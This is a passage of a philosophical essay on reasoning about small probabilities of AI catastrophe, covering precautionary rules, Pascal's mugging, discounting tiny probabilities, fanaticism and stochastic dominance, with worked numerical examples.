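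The principle doesn't specify whether to assess one release or all 500 together. A company naturally considers its next product, while someone worried about extinction considers the whole development of AI. No single release obviously crosses the threshold, because the threshold is vague and one more system seems to make no difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians to focus on the short term, as they have with climate change, and so doubts that the principle will lead to a ban. A regulator could avoid this problem by limiting the total risk and giving each release a share of it, but she would then have to estimate the risk of each release.

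### Rules that use a range of probabilities

Other rules use a range of probabilities because nobody can defend a single number. One possible range comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the middle 90 percent of researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Leaving out the pandemic again, the expected value of building at full speed falls from 100 to 30 as the probability of danger rises from 0 to 70 percent. The expected value of building slowly falls from 90 to 58.5, and that of a ban stays at 50.

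A cautious rule is to choose the option with the best expected value at the worst probability in the range. This selects building slowly, with an expected value of 58.5. Unlike maximin, the rule doesn't treat the worst outcome as certain, so it doesn't automatically lead to a ban. But as people claim to know less, the range widens and the rule behaves more like maximin. If the range extends to 100 percent, building slowly falls to 45 and the ban becomes the best option, at 50.

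The rule still works when the pandemic is included, but it can give a different result. Even with the widest range for the danger from AI, the ban no longer ranks first once the probability of the pandemic might exceed 10 percent, because the ban's worst expected value then drops below 45. Someone who thinks the pandemic can't be more than 1 percent likely can still choose the ban. How much the possibility of catastrophic precaution matters therefore depends on how probable it is.

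One can also object that looking only at the worst end of the range is arbitrary. A more permissive rule rejects an option only if some other option does better at every probability in the range. With a range of 0 to 70 percent, it rejects the ban, because building slowly has a higher expected value at every point. It allows either speed, because full speed is better if the probability is below about 18 percent and slow building is better above that. A 10 percent chance of the pandemic would move the dividing line to about 26 percent, because it makes delay riskier.

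The permissive rule leaves the choice open, which is appropriate because people with defensible estimates disagree about whether the danger is above or below 18 percent. They could still agree to drop the ban, or to look for evidence that would narrow the range. The scores matter as much as the probabilities. Someone who gives life without advanced AI a score of 80 rather than 50 would choose the ban under the cautious rule, with the same range of probabilities and no pandemic.

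## Is concern about AI a case of Pascal's mugging?

Some sceptics think the case for acting on AI risk is flawed because it relies on enormous stakes. If preventing a large enough disaster justifies any expense, however unlikely the disaster, then anyone can demand anything by describing one that is large enough. Philosophers call such a demand a *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal, the 17th-century mathematician who argued that even a slight chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

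### The mugger's offer

The case comes from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined a stranger who claims that our world is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, in a tower about 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger still.

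The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected loss is negligible only if the probability that he is telling the truth is below about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3, and ordinary reasoning doesn't produce probabilities that small. One formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, halves the initial probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. Twenty bits lower it to about 1 in a million. But 3↑↑↑↑3 takes only a few more symbols to write than 3↑↑3, so the larger threat is only slightly less probable. The case is a paradox because the mugger can increase the size of the threat much faster than its probability falls.

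Yudkowsky was mainly worried about how an AI would respond to Pascal's mugging. A person would dismiss the mugger's threat, but an AI that mechanically maximised expected value might let one such threat outweigh everything else in its calculations.

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return ten times its contents the next day. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal answers that he is much less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100. He can refuse because the more the mugger promises, the less likely Pascal thinks he is to pay.

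The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. He has now fixed the probability before hearing the payoff. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected gain in days is

$$\frac{1}{10^{16}} \times 10^{18} - 1 = 99.$$

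Pascal hands over the wallet. Every number in the mugging is finite, so critics can't blame the strange result on an infinite reward, as they could with his original wager.

### Ways of refusing

One reply is that the mugger might just as well do the opposite, and kill the people because someone paid him. Yudkowsky returned to the problem in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) and rejected this reply, because it works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. What the mugger says is at least slight evidence of what he will do, and a slight difference in probability multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is still enormous.

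In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, describes a mugger who claims to be an alien in need. If everybody paid, con artists making this claim would soon absorb the planet's resources, leaving nothing for a real alien who turned up later. Cohen would therefore ask for evidence first. That is good policy, but his argument against paying one improbable alien relies on the possibility of another.

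Yudkowsky's favorite answer, which he calls a *leverage penalty*, comes from the economist Robin Hanson. If one person controls the fate of $N$ people, hardly any of those $N$ people can be in such a position themselves. Before you look at any evidence, your chance of having that much influence is therefore only about 1 in $N$. The expected number of lives at stake is then about one, however large the mugger makes $N$.

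The penalty can make people impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. If $N$ is large enough, no evidence a human brain could absorb would make his claim probable. A physicist would also have to reject a well-tested theory if it implied that humanity could have that many descendants. Yudkowsky proposed a partial solution. If the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying, seeing it raises the probability of his claim to a billion in $N$, and paying him saves a billion lives in expectation. You would then give him five dollars even though you were practically certain he was lying. Yudkowsky found this odd and called the problem "wide open", but he had no better solution.

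Another answer is to limit how good an outcome can be. If no outcome can be more than a trillion times as good as a happy day, the mugger cannot keep raising the offer to make up for a low probability. One could also treat tiny probabilities as zero, but this raises other difficulties.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, suggests that rationality doesn't require maximising expected value and only forbids choosing a stochastically dominated option. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. A 2 percent chance of $100, for example, dominates a 1 percent chance of $100. Taken alone, a small chance of a huge benefit doesn't dominate a small but certain benefit, because the certain one is more likely to do at least a little good. But anyone who cares about the total value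 in the universe is already very unsure how much there is. Given that uncertainty, a small, certain benefit such as one extra life makes almost no difference to the chance of reaching any particular total, so the small chance of a huge benefit can become dominant.

The required probability of the good outcome depends on the gamble. Suppose an action has a 50 percent chance of killing one person and some smaller chance of saving two. It has positive expected value when the chance of saving them is above 25 percent, and in Tarsney's example it dominates doing nothing above about 25.2 percent. If the action could save 2,000 lives instead, the two thresholds are 0.025 percent and about 0.3 percent, so the rule gives people much more room to decline long shots. Tarsney then compares certainly saving one life with a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. He puts the cut-off below which people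 may either take or decline the gamble at no more than about 1 in a billion. The cut-off rises with the number of lives saved for certain, roughly a thousandfold for a thousand lives.

### The charge against AI safety

Cohen thinks a prominent case for AI safety works like Pascal's mugging. In a reply to a reader, he calls it "the same structure of argument", in which people multiply an enormous benefit by a very small chance that their money will bring it about. He supports AI safety research, but he wants the money to go to the approaches with the best likely return, and some of the funded work seems to him to have nothing to do with AI.

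*Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* gives the usual reply that people who worry about AI generally think disaster is plausible, and perhaps probable. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent. Even 0.01 percent, the most that LeCun allows, is a trillion times the probability that Pascal gave his mugger. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any charitable appeal with high stakes, whether or not the probability is low, and he regrets inventing the term.

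Some critics who call AI risk "Pascalian" object to basing laws on personal credences that no track record supports, rather than to the size of the probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same objection, and pointing out that the credences are high doesn't answer it.

### Whose action, and how much difference it makes

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that both sides are looking at the wrong number. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think there is a one in a "bajillion" chance that he can, and he reminds you that the toss will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When you object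 that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50 percent.

Nobody should find that persuasive. The 50 percent is the baseline risk, and handing over the wallet reduces it by only half of one in a bajillion, because the coin might have landed heads anyway. Similarly, a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe doesn't show that a donor or researcher can do anything about it.

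Thornley still rejects the charge, because he thinks his readers' chances of averting a catastrophe are high enough. He argues that the future of AI is unsettled and that his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from the presidents and company heads who will shape it. This is the weakest part of the essay. Most people are a few acquaintances away from a president but have no influence on one. The argument makes one in a bajillion look far too low, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. One commenter asked Thornley for his estimate, and how high it would have to be to justify devoting a career to the problem.

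Another commenter called the argument a straw man, since everyone he knew who disliked donating to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Thornley replied that this was his point and that they were considering the right probability, which was also the one Cohen had considered.

A third objection was that people usually cite high estimates when discussing what governments should do. If the risk is high, the United States government could probably lower it. Thornley agreed, but said he had mostly heard high estimates used to reassure individuals who feared they were being mugged into a career in AI safety. An estimate of 10 percent can therefore be a good answer for a government without being a good one for a graduate student.

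Thornley also accepted that anyone who might avert a catastrophe might cause one. People in the field think some of their colleagues' respected projects increase the danger, but disagree about which ones. As with the $10 billion programme, the chance of doing harm has to be subtracted from the chance of doing good.

### A share in a joint effort

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, each contributes

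$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Suppose 10,000 people could each reduce the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, each would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If all 10,000 refused to act because the probability was so small, they would together give up a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, or 80 million expected lives. A commenter on Thornley's essay made this point by changing the story of the coin. In the commenter's version, a huge number of people could each hand over a wallet, and all the wallets together were certain to do an immense amount of good. It would be silly for everyone to refuse because each wallet mattered so little.

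Adding up the contributions helps only if the total is substantial, though. In the original story, the doubt is whether the stranger has any power over the coin, and that doubt would remain even if a thousand more people handed over their wallets. Likewise, if the whole approach of AI safety research is hopeless, all 10,000 contributions fail. A sceptic can therefore accept the arithmetic but deny that the joint effort would reduce the risk by anything close to one percentage point.

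The average can also differ a lot from what the next recruit would add. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calls a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk a "microdoom" and estimates how many a career averts, using three deliberately simple models:

| Assumption | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|
| Growing from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, with everyone contributing equally | 10 |
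| A workforce of 100,000 would lower it by 20 points, but each recruit adds less than the one before | 49 for the next recruit |
| 350 people already lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do nine-tenths of the good | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |

These models assume that AI risk is above 20 percent. They also assume the total reduction in risk, so they give a sceptic no evidence that the work achieves anything. The results depend on how many people already work in the field. In the second model, someone who joins 10,000 others averts fewer than two microdooms. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 calculation, values an extra early-career researcher at a few million dollars of donations a year, but it also depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows.

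### Votes, engines and asteroids

Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argued in 2022 that people routinely act on probabilities of about 1 in a million without anyone calling it Pascal's mugging. Voting is one of his examples. The chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly 1 to 10 divided by the number of voters, so with 50 million voters it might be 1 in 10 million. If the better party would make each of 80 million citizens $100 better off, a vote for it is worth $800 to the country in expectation. In a larger country the chance is smaller but more people benefit, so the value of a vote hardly changes.

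A commenter on Thornley's essay objected to this comparison because democracy needs most people to vote, so each voter helps maintain the system even when her vote doesn't change the result. A researcher whose work on AI safety fails may have made no comparable contribution.

Lewis's other examples don't have this problem. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can land safely without it. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots nevertheless practise for it in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Astronomers have spent decades looking for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance of such a collision is roughly 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. Lewis claims only that "Pascal's mugging" is the wrong objection when the probability is 1 in a million or above, not that we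 should treat a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ the same way.

He also points out that the size of a risk depends on how finely we divide it. By his rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking adds about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Someone who did this once a day for 80 years would have about a 20 percent chance of being hit.

Most of these precautions take little time or effort, whereas a career in AI safety takes decades and so has to achieve more. It would achieve enough to make up for its length if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in a million. Over an 80,000-hour career, that would save 0.1 lives per hour. By comparison, a five-minute briefing that lowers the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 10 million on a plane with 150 people aboard saves about 0.00018 lives per hour of briefing, less than one five-hundredth as many.

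Judging whether it is right is much harder, because airlines have records of millions of flights but nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes. One reader of Lewis's essay proposed calling a probability Pascalian only if it is both tiny and poorly supported. On this view, it would be reasonable to act on a 1 in a trillion chance from a tested model of asteroid orbits, but not on an equally small chance that someone had more or less made up. Lewis preferred to lower the estimate to reflect the doubt, by several orders of magnitude if necessary, and then take the lower figure at face value. His approach seems better, because weak support for a number is a reason to move it towards what we would otherwise expect, which need not be zero.

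### Arguments that need an astronomical future

The charge of mugging fits some arguments for reducing existential risk much better than others. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposes that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives. Bostrom estimates that there could be 10⁵² lives if our descendants spread through space and live as software. He argues that even if this figure has only a 1 percent chance of being right, reducing the risk by "a mere one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is worth vastly more than a billion lives.

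Bostrom values a 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a question from a reader who couldn't reproduce this result, points to an error. A 1 percent chance of 10⁵² lives is 10⁵⁰ expected lives, so the reduction is worth 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times Bostrom's figure. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it shows how little numbers this large mean to people.

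The value of a risk reduction, in expected lives, depends on whom we count:

| Risk reduction | 8 billion people alive now | 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth | 10⁵⁰ expected future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 100 million | 10⁴² |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | Less than a ten-billionth | A ten-thousandth | 10³⁰ |

A reduction of 1 in a million is valuable in every column, so someone can defend it without mentioning future generations, as Shulman and Thornley do for their government programme. The reduction of 1 in 10²⁰ has no noticeable value for people alive now, or even for a billion years of people on Earth. Its value depends entirely on the last column, and it is far below Tarsney's cut-off of 1 in a billion. Anyone who asks for money on that basis is in much the same position as the mugger.

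Bostrom doesn't think the danger is that remote. He reports that people who have studied existential risk typically estimate the total risk this century at 10 to 20 percent. He also presents the priority of reducing existential risk as a rule of thumb, and accepts that there are other moral goals. But his calculation would work just as well for someone with a tiny chance of helping, which makes it vulnerable to the charge of Pascal's mugging.

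*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* exploits that weakness. The mugger, now in a pub, asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He doesn't need magic, because the long-term future could plausibly be enormous and any everyday action has some tiny chance of affecting it. If buying the pint raised humanity's chance of reaching Bostrom's larger future by even 1 in 10⁴⁰, the purchase would be worth a trillion lives in expectation.

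Hanson's penalty doesn't remove this problem, since it targets claims of influence that no evidence could support. Yudkowsky allows for a future of about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. Being among the few people early enough to affect all of it would be an astonishing coincidence, but he thinks we can establish that we are on Earth and early just by looking around. Thorstad gives a better reason for doubt, which is that if danger continues, the future is probably much shorter than these numbers imply.

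Treating extinction as an infinite loss makes the problem worse, because it hides differences in probability. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), Leben applies Pascal's reasoning to whether to build AI at all. AI might cause human extinction, but humanity might also die out because it lacked an AI that could have saved it. Leben argues that if both disasters are plausible and infinitely bad, they cancel out, leaving the ordinary benefits of AI as a reason to build it. But they cancel out only if we ignore how probable each one is. If building AI carries a 5 percent risk of extinction and not building it carries a 0.1 percent risk, building it adds 4.9 percentage points of risk, and its benefits have to be large enough to justify that increase.

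## Can it be rational to treat a small probability as zero?

*Discounting small probabilities* means treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions. Someone who does this can still believe that an unlikely event is possible, but she leaves it out of her calculations, as most people ignore the risk of a meteorite strike when they plan a weekend. Pascal could have kept his wallet by treating the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion as zero, because a reward with zero probability has no expected value, however large the reward is.

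*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) traces the idea back at least to a 1714 letter by the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. Bernoulli was trying to solve the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle he had devised himself. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, then ¼ × $4, and so on), and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximised expected value would give everything she owned to play, even though she would have a 75 percent chance of winning $4 or less. Bernoulli's solution was to ignore the very improbable prizes.

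### How small is small enough?

Bernoulli's solution needs a threshold. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) gives three published proposals and the reasons for them. The last column of the table below shows what the St. Petersburg game is worth if a player ignores every prize less probable than the threshold.

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
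| Buffon, French naturalist (1777) | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore | $13 |
| Condorcet, French mathematician (1785) | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, which keeps nobody awake | $17 |
| Bradley Monton, philosopher (2019) | 1 in 2 quadrillion | About the chance of 50 tails in a row, which he treats as zero | $50 |

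Monton considers the threshold subjective within reason. Sensible people could choose different small thresholds and need not use his, but a threshold of one half would be irrational.

Regulators have a similar idea called *de minimis* risk, a risk too small to bother with. In the 1970s the US Food and Drug Administration treated a 1 in a million lifetime risk of cancer as insignificant when it set limits for traces of animal drugs in food. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a 1 in a million yearly risk of death as a guideline for "broadly acceptable" risks, because it is tiny compared with the risks of ordinary life. Tarsney notes that writers on de minimis risk tend to treat it as a rule of thumb for officials rather than a principle of rationality. A rule of thumb is easier to defend, since an agency with limited staff has to ignore some risks and can reconsider them later.

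Buffon's reason is weaker than it looks, because people can habitually ignore a risk without being willing to count it as zero when asked to choose. A 56-year-old may ignore his chance of dying today because he can do little about it before tomorrow. If he treated it as zero, he would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death for a penny. The US government's value of a statistical life implies that people would pay about $1,180 to avoid that risk, and aircraft regulators worry about failures with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

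### Dividing risks and adding them up

The simplest version, which Kosonen calls *naive discounting*, ignores every outcome with a probability below the threshold and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The result depends on how one describes the outcomes. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and someone divides it into a million equally likely routes according to the date, the system involved and what goes wrong. Each route has a probability of 1 in 20 million. With Buffon's threshold, she should ignore every route, although she should take the catastrophe seriously if she counts it as a single outcome.

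One possible solution is to treat equally good outcomes as the same outcome. But if humanity died out on a Tuesday instead of a Monday, everyone would have lived one more day, so the two outcomes differ slightly in value. The risk of extinction therefore divides into many small risks again. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives the extreme example of an ideally sharp dart, whose chance of hitting any particular point on a dartboard may be zero. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes could therefore ignore every place the dart could land.

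Small risks also add up, as they do for someone who crosses the road every day without looking. If a factory has a thousand separate hazards, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an explosion this year, a manager who used Buffon's threshold would ignore all of them, even though together they give the factory about a 1 percent chance of exploding.

Monton and Nicholas Smith, who also defends discounting, reply that people should consider similar choices together and not discount if the combined probability is above the threshold. That works for the factory, but it requires a rule about which choices belong together. The precautionary principle had the same problem when it permitted each release of an AI system but forbade the whole series.

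Naive discounting also conflicts with *dominance*, the principle that an option is better than another if it is never worse and might turn out better. Suppose pressing a button has no downside and a 1 in a trillion chance of saving a life. Under naive discounting, pressing it is no better than doing nothing. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves this case, but Kosonen shows that more complicated cases still violate dominance.

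### Cutting off the extremes

*Tail discounting* avoids some of these problems. It ranks possible outcomes from worst to best, ignores a small slice of probability at each end, and calculates the expected value of the rest. With Buffon's threshold, this means ignoring the worst and best 0.01 percent. Dividing a catastrophe that has a 5 percent probability into a million routes makes no difference, because together the routes still take up 5 percent of the ranking. If the ignored outcomes are used to break ties, tail discounting also satisfies dominance.

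Kosonen's main objection is that a tail discounter can end up paying for something she could have had for free. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) gives an example with two boxes, where there is a 10 percent chance that both are "winners" and a 90 percent chance that both are "losers".

| | Winners, jackpot (5%) | Winners, no jackpot (5%) | Losers (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
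| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

To keep the numbers simple, suppose her threshold is just above 5 percent, which is far higher than anyone recommends. She ignores the risky box's best and worst outcomes, so she values it at $20. The safe box is worth 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $10 = $109, so she pays a dollar to have it instead of the risky one.

Then she learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are losers, the risky box holds $20 and the safe one $10. If they are winners, the risky box has a 50 percent chance of holding $1 million, which is far too probable to ignore. Either way she now prefers the risky box and pays another dollar to swap, although she could have taken it for nothing at the start. Someone who foresees the swap can avoid this trap, but Barrett describes a variation that catches her too.

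Barrett replies that people who never discount small probabilities have similar problems. For example, someone who gives the St. Petersburg game infinite value prefers a ticket for it to any prize it could pay. She would therefore trade whatever she wins, plus a dollar, for another ticket.

### Does discounting rule out work on existential risk?

Kosonen examines three arguments that it does, and rejects all of them.

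In response to the argument that existential risks are too improbable to count, she says that most published estimates are well above any reasonable threshold. Even the cautious figure she uses for an AI catastrophe this century, 1 in 1,000, is ten times Buffon's threshold. She adds that even if extinction were extremely improbable, tail discounting might not ignore it, because the method ignores only the best and worst outcomes. If there is a real chance of a future with so much human and animal suffering that extinction would be better, extinction is somewhere in the middle of the ranking. Someone who thinks nothing could be worse than extinction will put it at the bottom, where tail discounting ignores it if its probability is below the threshold.

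Kosonen's estimates suggest that work on existential risk can be valuable even without space colonies and vast numbers of digital minds, the improbable futures on which some argue its value depends. She compares two ways of donating $10,000. Spent on antimalarial bednets, it saves about 2.5 lives. For AI safety, she assumes that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of a 1 in 1,000 risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000, so $10,000 would reduce the risk by 1 in 10 billion. That is worth more than 2.5 lives if over 25 billion people can be expected to live more than a century from now. With a population of 11 billion and lifespans of 80 years, humanity would have to last about 265 years in expectation.

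So the case for AI safety holds without space colonies, but only if we count future generations. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, reducing the risk by 1 in 10 billion saves an expected 0.8 lives, fewer than bednets would save. Both results also depend on what $1 billion would achieve, which nobody has measured.

The hardest argument for Kosonen to answer is that one person is too unlikely to make a difference. It fits *state discounting*, a version of the rule that ignores improbable states of the world rather than improbable outcomes. An AI catastrophe might happen whatever a donor does, be avoided whatever she does, or depend on her $10,000 donation. The chance that it depends on her donation is 1 in 10 billion. If she ignores that possibility, she will conclude that donating achieves nothing.

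State discounting can rank a worse plan above a better one. Suppose the threshold is just above 2 percent and humanity will survive for a billion years if nobody does anything. One space programme offers a 3 percent chance of two billion years and a 2 percent chance of five billion. Another offers a 4 percent chance of two billion and a 1 percent chance of five billion. The chance of five billion years is below the threshold for both programmes, so someone who ignores it prefers the second for its higher chance of two billion. But Kosonen stipulates that the first programme does at least as well as the second whatever happens, and sometimes does better.

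She also imagines an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. Many countries have a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it, but if enough of them fire, they will probably succeed. If each country ignores its own tiny chance and saves the cost of firing, the asteroid hits. A defender of discounting could reply that each country should consider what they can all achieve together. But then donors to AI safety should also consider their joint effect, which may be large enough to count. Kosonen concludes that state discounting either gives absurd advice about the asteroid or gives no reason to abandon work on existential risk.

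A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Kosonen's argument, doubts that donors should count their joint effect. The commenter argues that someone who judges actions by their consequences can choose only her own actions, so it is unclear why she should care what a group would achieve if its other members did things she can't control. Even with this objection, defenders of state discounting still need to solve the asteroid problem.

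### The cost of never discounting

If all these rules have faults, one might decide never to discount. That leads to *fanaticism*, the view that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a sufficiently greater good. In Barrett's example, you can give money to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives, or to research on a mythical substance. The research has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of leading to 10²⁷ happy lives, which is a billion lives in expectation. A fanatic who maximises expected value funds the research instead of saving the 1,000 people.

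The problem is worse if value can be infinite. Almost nobody can be certain that an infinitely good outcome is impossible, and on Barrett's account a fanatic would choose any chance of one, however small, over any finite benefit. She should therefore spend her life seeking the action most likely to bring an infinite reward.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that this is counterintuitive but argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment cited there, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. These experiments show that people ignore probabilities they ought to consider, which also counts against thresholds as high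 as Buffon's. But they don't show that people are wrong to ignore a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸.

A reader of Kosonen's interview defended discounting with a childhood example. The reader had believed that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion and, without the habit of ignoring such risks, might have spent a lot of effort trying not to move. The reader argued that people are bad at judging very small probabilities, so it is sensible to ignore them. This is a good reason for a rule of thumb, but the child's mistake was to think that moving could cause an explosion at all, and correcting that belief would have been enough.

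### Thousands of reasonable trades

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas devised a series of trades that poses a problem for every view about small probabilities. In Barrett's version, you start with the certainty of saving one life. Someone then offers you a 99 percent chance of saving 10 lives instead, which seems clearly better. The next trade offers about a 98 percent chance of saving 100, and the one after that a 97 percent chance of saving 1,000. Each trade multiplies the probability by 0.99 and the number of lives by ten. After 6,000 trades, you have less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ lives, so you will almost certainly save nobody.

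You can accept the whole series and conclude that the final gamble is better than saving one person for certain, which is fanaticism. You can refuse one of the trades, turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a slight drop in probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or you can say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means rejecting *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

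People who treat small probabilities as zero choose timidity. If you used Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, you would accept 916 trades and refuse the 917th, even though it would multiply the prize by ten and lower the probability of winning only from 1.004 to 0.994 in 10,000. If you used Monton's threshold, you would refuse the 3,506th trade.

Barrett defends timidity by making the threshold vague. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. In the same way, no single trade seems to turn a probability that matters into one that doesn't, yet 99 percent clearly matters and 1 in 10²⁶ may not. A vague threshold is more believable than Condorcet's 1 in 144,768. You can't use it to work out which trade to refuse, but people often have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line, as parents do when they decide a child is old enough to walk to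 school alone.

Wilkinson concedes that timidity may be worth accepting to avoid fanaticism, but has another objection. Suppose that no prize, however large, would make a 1 in a quadrillion chance better than certainly saving 1,000 lives, but that a large enough prize would make it better than certainly saving one. If every number of lives in the second choice is multiplied by 1,000, you must switch from the gamble to the safe option, although the probabilities and proportions are the same and each life is worth as much as before. To avoid this, you would have to prefer a sure benefit of any size, even a single happy minute, to a 1 in a quadrillion chance of any prize. Then somewhere between that probability and certainty, a tiny difference in probability would have to outweigh any difference in the size of the prize.

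### Lives that the choice does not affect

Wilkinson's most surprising argument uses stochastic dominance. Tarsney's 2019 rule uses the same test and forbids only stochastically dominated options. In Barrett's illustration of the argument, which has five equally likely possibilities, you can either save one life for certain or take a 20 percent chance of saving 1,000. The 20 percent stands in for a much smaller probability. You don't know how many people survive elsewhere, but your choice doesn't affect that number.

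| | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total if you save one life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if you take the gamble | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Saving one life leads to a total of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each with a 20 percent chance. The gamble leads to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000 with the same chances, so it stochastically dominates the safe option. Someone who would refuse the gamble if nobody else were involved must now accept it to avoid choosing a dominated option. Tarsney's rule therefore lets people decline a long shot when they know everything else about the world, but sometimes requires them to take it when they are uncertain about the rest.

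Wilkinson extends the argument to ancient history. Suppose you care about the total value of the world, including the lives of people in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, and are extremely unsure how good those lives were. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the long shot dominates, so you must accept it. But if years of research told you exactly how good those lives were, the uncertainty would be gone and you would refuse the long shot, whatever you had found. Wilkinson considers it more absurd than fanaticism to have to accept a bet that you know you would refuse if you learned more.

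Barrett's reply draws on a result by the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, fanatic or not, must sometimes let parts of the world that her choice doesn't affect change her decision. Suppose you already hold a ticket for a St. Petersburg game and can choose one of two more, each with the same odds as yours. One always pays the same as your ticket, so your ticket and this one together pay 4, 8, 16 and so on, with chances of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The other tends to pay a lot when yours pays little, so your ticket and that one together pay 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same chances. The second pair is clearly better, although the two new tickets are equally good on their own.

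Russell's result weakens Wilkinson's argument, since fanatics face the problem too. But they face it only in games with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas people who reject fanaticism face it in simple gambles like the one in the table. Barrett answers that nobody can rule out such infinite games in the wider world, so the difference is small in practice.

### Ignoring small differences

Barrett leans towards *difference-making discounting*, a version of the rule that removes the influence of distant events. It compares each action with what would have happened otherwise and ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference. Survivors elsewhere and ancient civilisations then don't affect the decision, because the choice doesn't change them. Barrett admits that this version sometimes recommends a stochastically dominated option.

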